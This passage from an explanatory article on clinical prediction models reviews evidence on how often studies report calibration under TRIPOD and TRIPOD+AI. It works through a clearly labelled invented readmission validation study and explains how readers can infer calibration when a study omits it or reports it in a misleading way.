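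A larger comparison, *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development*, found no improvement. A calibration plot accompanied 29% of internal validations from 2009 to 2014 and 28% of those from 2015 to 2019, while the share with a ROC curve rose from 28% to 47%. These figures describe internal validations from a broader literature, so they are compatible with the increase in leading journals. *Tufts PACE Clinical Predictive Model Registry*, which covers the years before TRIPOD, found that articles introducing new models increasingly reported discrimination between 1990 and 2015, but found no clear trend for calibration.

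There is little evidence yet on whether TRIPOD+AI has improved reporting. Shashwat Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality of Artificial Intelligence Prediction*, compared 522 abstracts on orthopedic models from the 18 months before and after the guideline was published. Of the earlier abstracts, 19% gave a confidence interval or similar measure of precision, compared with 17% of the later ones. The study did not count calibration separately, one person did all the scoring, and many of the later articles must have been finished before the guideline existed.

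Heus and colleagues found a calibration result for 29% of 170 models published just before TRIPOD appeared, compared with 79% for discrimination. Two reviews from 2026 found higher shares for calibration: 38 of 75 studies (51%) in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, and 70 of 156 model reports (45%) in *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*. The higher shares do not show that reporting has improved, because Heus and colleagues covered 37 fields and excluded machine-learning models. Only 11 of the 156 kidney transplant reports gave a calibration slope or intercept.

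*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that studies of statistical models followed 38% of TRIPOD on average, while machine-learning studies followed 28% of TRIPOD+AI. The two groups were scored on different checklists, which may explain part of the gap. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system that should make later comparisons easier.

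### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph describes an invented validation study of a model that predicts unplanned readmission to the hospital within 30 days.

> We applied the published model, without changes, to all 2,400 adults who left the hospital in 2025. Of these, 288 (12.0%) had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 15.4% in the development data. The model predicted 360 readmissions, an expected-to-observed (E/O) ratio of 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.39). The ratio was 1.28 (1.10 to 1.49) in men and 1.22 (1.05 to 1.43) in women. The calibration slope was 0.85 (0.73 to 0.97). On the smoothed calibration curve, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an observed risk of 9% (7% to 11%), and a predicted 40% to an observed 31% (26% to 36%). The AUC was 0.73 (0.70 to 0.76). The median predicted risk was 21% in patients with a readmission and 10%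 in the others, and 6% of all patients had a predicted risk above 40%. At the 20% threshold for offering a home visit, the model flagged 605 patients, of whom 155 had a readmission. Its net benefit was 0.018, compared with 0 for visiting nobody and −0.10 for visiting everyone. After recalibration (new log-odds = −0.48 + 0.85 × old log-odds), the model flagged 400 patients, of whom 118 had a readmission, for a net benefit of 0.020 in the same data.

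"Without changes" makes clear that the results belong to the published model and not to a version the researchers had already adjusted. With the numbers of patients and readmissions, the reader can check the percentages and judge whether the sample was large enough for a calibration curve. The readmission rate in the development data helps explain the error. The model's average prediction was 15%, close to that rate of 15.4%, so the new patients probably resembled the development patients on the predictors it uses. Their lower readmission rate may therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as better care after discharge.

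The E/O ratio is the main result, and its interval corresponds to an overestimation of between 12% and 39%. The intervals for men and women overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that the problem is worse in one sex. The slope shows that the predictions are also too extreme. At the two points given on the curve, the error is negligible for a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, but a doctor who quotes 40% to a patient should be quoting about 31%.

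The AUC is included because recalibration can't raise it, so if it were 0.55, the hospital would need a different model. The median predictions summarize the plot of predictions by outcome, and the 6% shows that the right-hand part of the calibration curve is based on few patients.

A 20% threshold means that the hospital accepts up to four unnecessary visits for each patient who would have been readmitted. Judged by net benefit, the model is useful at this threshold despite its overestimates. Recalibration would increase the net benefit only slightly, but would save about 200 visits. The recalibrated result is a little optimistic because the correction was fitted and tested on the same patients. Another hospital can use the formula to run a fairer test.

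The article should also show the calibration curve with a confidence band, the two distributions of predictions, and a decision curve. The abstract can report the AUC and the E/O ratio, with their intervals, in one sentence.

### How to read a study without calibration

If a study does not report calibration, the tool's calibration in that sample is unknown. Neither the omission nor a high AUC is evidence of how well calibrated the probabilities were, but the reader can often work out part of the answer.

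The reader first needs to know whether the tool gives probabilities at all. The validation study may treat it as only a points score even though its manual lists a risk for every score. If neither the manual nor the development paper gives any event rates, there are no predicted probabilities to test. The reader can then conclude only how well the tool ranks people, and should not attach a percentage to anyone's score.

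The reader can then look for observed event rates by score or risk category. Researchers sometimes publish these to show that high scorers have more events, without comparing the rates with the tool's predictions. Even if the predictions are unavailable, the rates show how common the event was at each level in that sample.

If both are available, rebuild the expected and observed counts. Suppose a study of 800 people reports only an AUC and the first, second and fourth columns of this table, and the tool's manual supplies the third:

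| Category | People | Risk in the manual | Observed events | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 5% | 18 | 20 |
| Medium | 300 | 15% | 33 | 45 |
| High | 100 | 40% | 28 | 40 |
| All | 800 | | 79 | 105 |

The E/O ratio is 105/79, or 1.33, with a confidence interval of about 1.08 to 1.64. If the outcome and follow-up period match the manual's, the reader can conclude that the tool overestimated risk in this sample. Three categories are too few to show the shape of the calibration curve.

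Sometimes the manual gives only a range for each category. If the ranges here were 0–10%, 10–20% and 20–60%, the expected number could be anywhere from 50 to 160. The observed number, 79, falls between those limits, so the reader could not tell whether the tool was well calibrated.

A study without such a table may still report sensitivity and specificity at a cutoff, which can sometimes reveal that a tool overestimates risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the event, and a cutoff of 30% predicted risk gives a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 80%. The tool then flags 50 people with the event and 180 without it, so 22% of those flagged have the event (confidence interval 17% to 28%). Everyone flagged has a predicted risk of at least 30%, which implies at least 69 events among them, but only 50 occurred. The reader may conclude that the tool overestimated the risk of the people it flagged,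 but not by how much. If the observed rate is above the cutoff, this check can't show whether the tool overestimated risk. For example, if 35% of the flagged people had the event, their average predicted risk could have been 35% or 60%.

When none of this is possible, the reader can compare the base rates in the validation and development data. A large difference is a reason to doubt the probabilities, but it does not show whether they are too high or too low, as with the Innsbruck heart patients. Similar base rates do not establish good calibration either. The reader will usually have to look up the development paper to make the comparison. Collins and colleagues found that just nine of the 45 articles that only validated existing models compared their participants with those in the development data.

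The last step is to ask the authors for grouped data, such as a table that divides people into ten groups by predicted risk and gives the number of people, the sum of their predictions and the number of events in each group. The table takes a few lines of code to produce and contains no individual records. The reader can use it to calculate the E/O ratio and draw a rough calibration plot.

Authors may not be able to supply missing calibration results. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models for outcomes* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven models for patients who develop peritonitis, an abdominal infection, during dialysis. The reviewers asked all seven study teams for the calibration slope and intercept. Five replied, but none could provide anything beyond what they had published. Grouped counts require less statistical work than a slope, but a study team can produce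 them only if it still has the data.

Researchers can spare readers this step by publishing two columns, the predictions and the outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues did so for the 894 women in the ADNEX study, although they could not release the full dataset. Systematic reviewers can also use unpublished results. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Snell, Levis and colleagues, 2023) provides a reporting guideline for reviews that take performance figures from publications or directly from study authors.

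If the authors do not reply, calibration remains unknown, and their silence is not a sign that it is poor. A reader who only needs a ranking can rely on the AUC, but anyone who wants to quote the tool's percentages or apply a risk threshold should check its calibration on local data first.

### Reports that only look complete

Some studies report a calibration result that doesn't give readers the information they need. The most familiar example is a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value without the size or direction of the error. Only one of the seven peritonitis models had been externally validated, and its only calibration result was from a Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Wu and colleagues considered the calibration reporting incomplete and rated the model's overall risk of bias as unclear.

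A perfect calibration curve may come from the development data, so researchers should state in the caption which patients it describes. PROBAST+AI, by Moons and colleagues, includes a question on whether researchers avoided relying only on performance in the data used to build the model.

The curve may also belong to a different version of the tool. Collins and colleagues often could not tell whether a published result referred to the full regression model or to the simplified points score. Rounding the coefficients changes the predictions, so a good curve for the regression model does not show that the points score used on the ward is well calibrated.

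Artificially balanced data are a less obvious problem. When an event is rare, some machine-learning researchers duplicate the cases with the event until they make up half of the training data. If the true base rate is 5%, this multiplies everyone's predicted odds by about 19, so a patient with a real risk of 5% gets a prediction of 50%. The model will greatly overestimate risk in an ordinary clinic, but it will look well calibrated if the researchers balance the test data in the same way. PROBAST+AI therefore includes a question about whether the model was evaluated on data that had not been balanced. A reader can check whether the event rate in the test data is plausible for real patients.

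A calibration curve without a histogram of predicted risks doesn't show when part of the curve is based on only a few people. In the invented readmission study, only about 1% of the patients, some 23 people, would have a predicted risk above 60%, yet that range takes up two fifths of the horizontal axis.

An ECE is hard to interpret if the paper does not give the number of bins. With 2,400 patients like those in the invented study, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.015 with ten equal-sized bins and about 0.05 with 100. A reported ECE of 0.05 could therefore mean that the predictions are off by five percentage points or that the model is perfectly calibrated.
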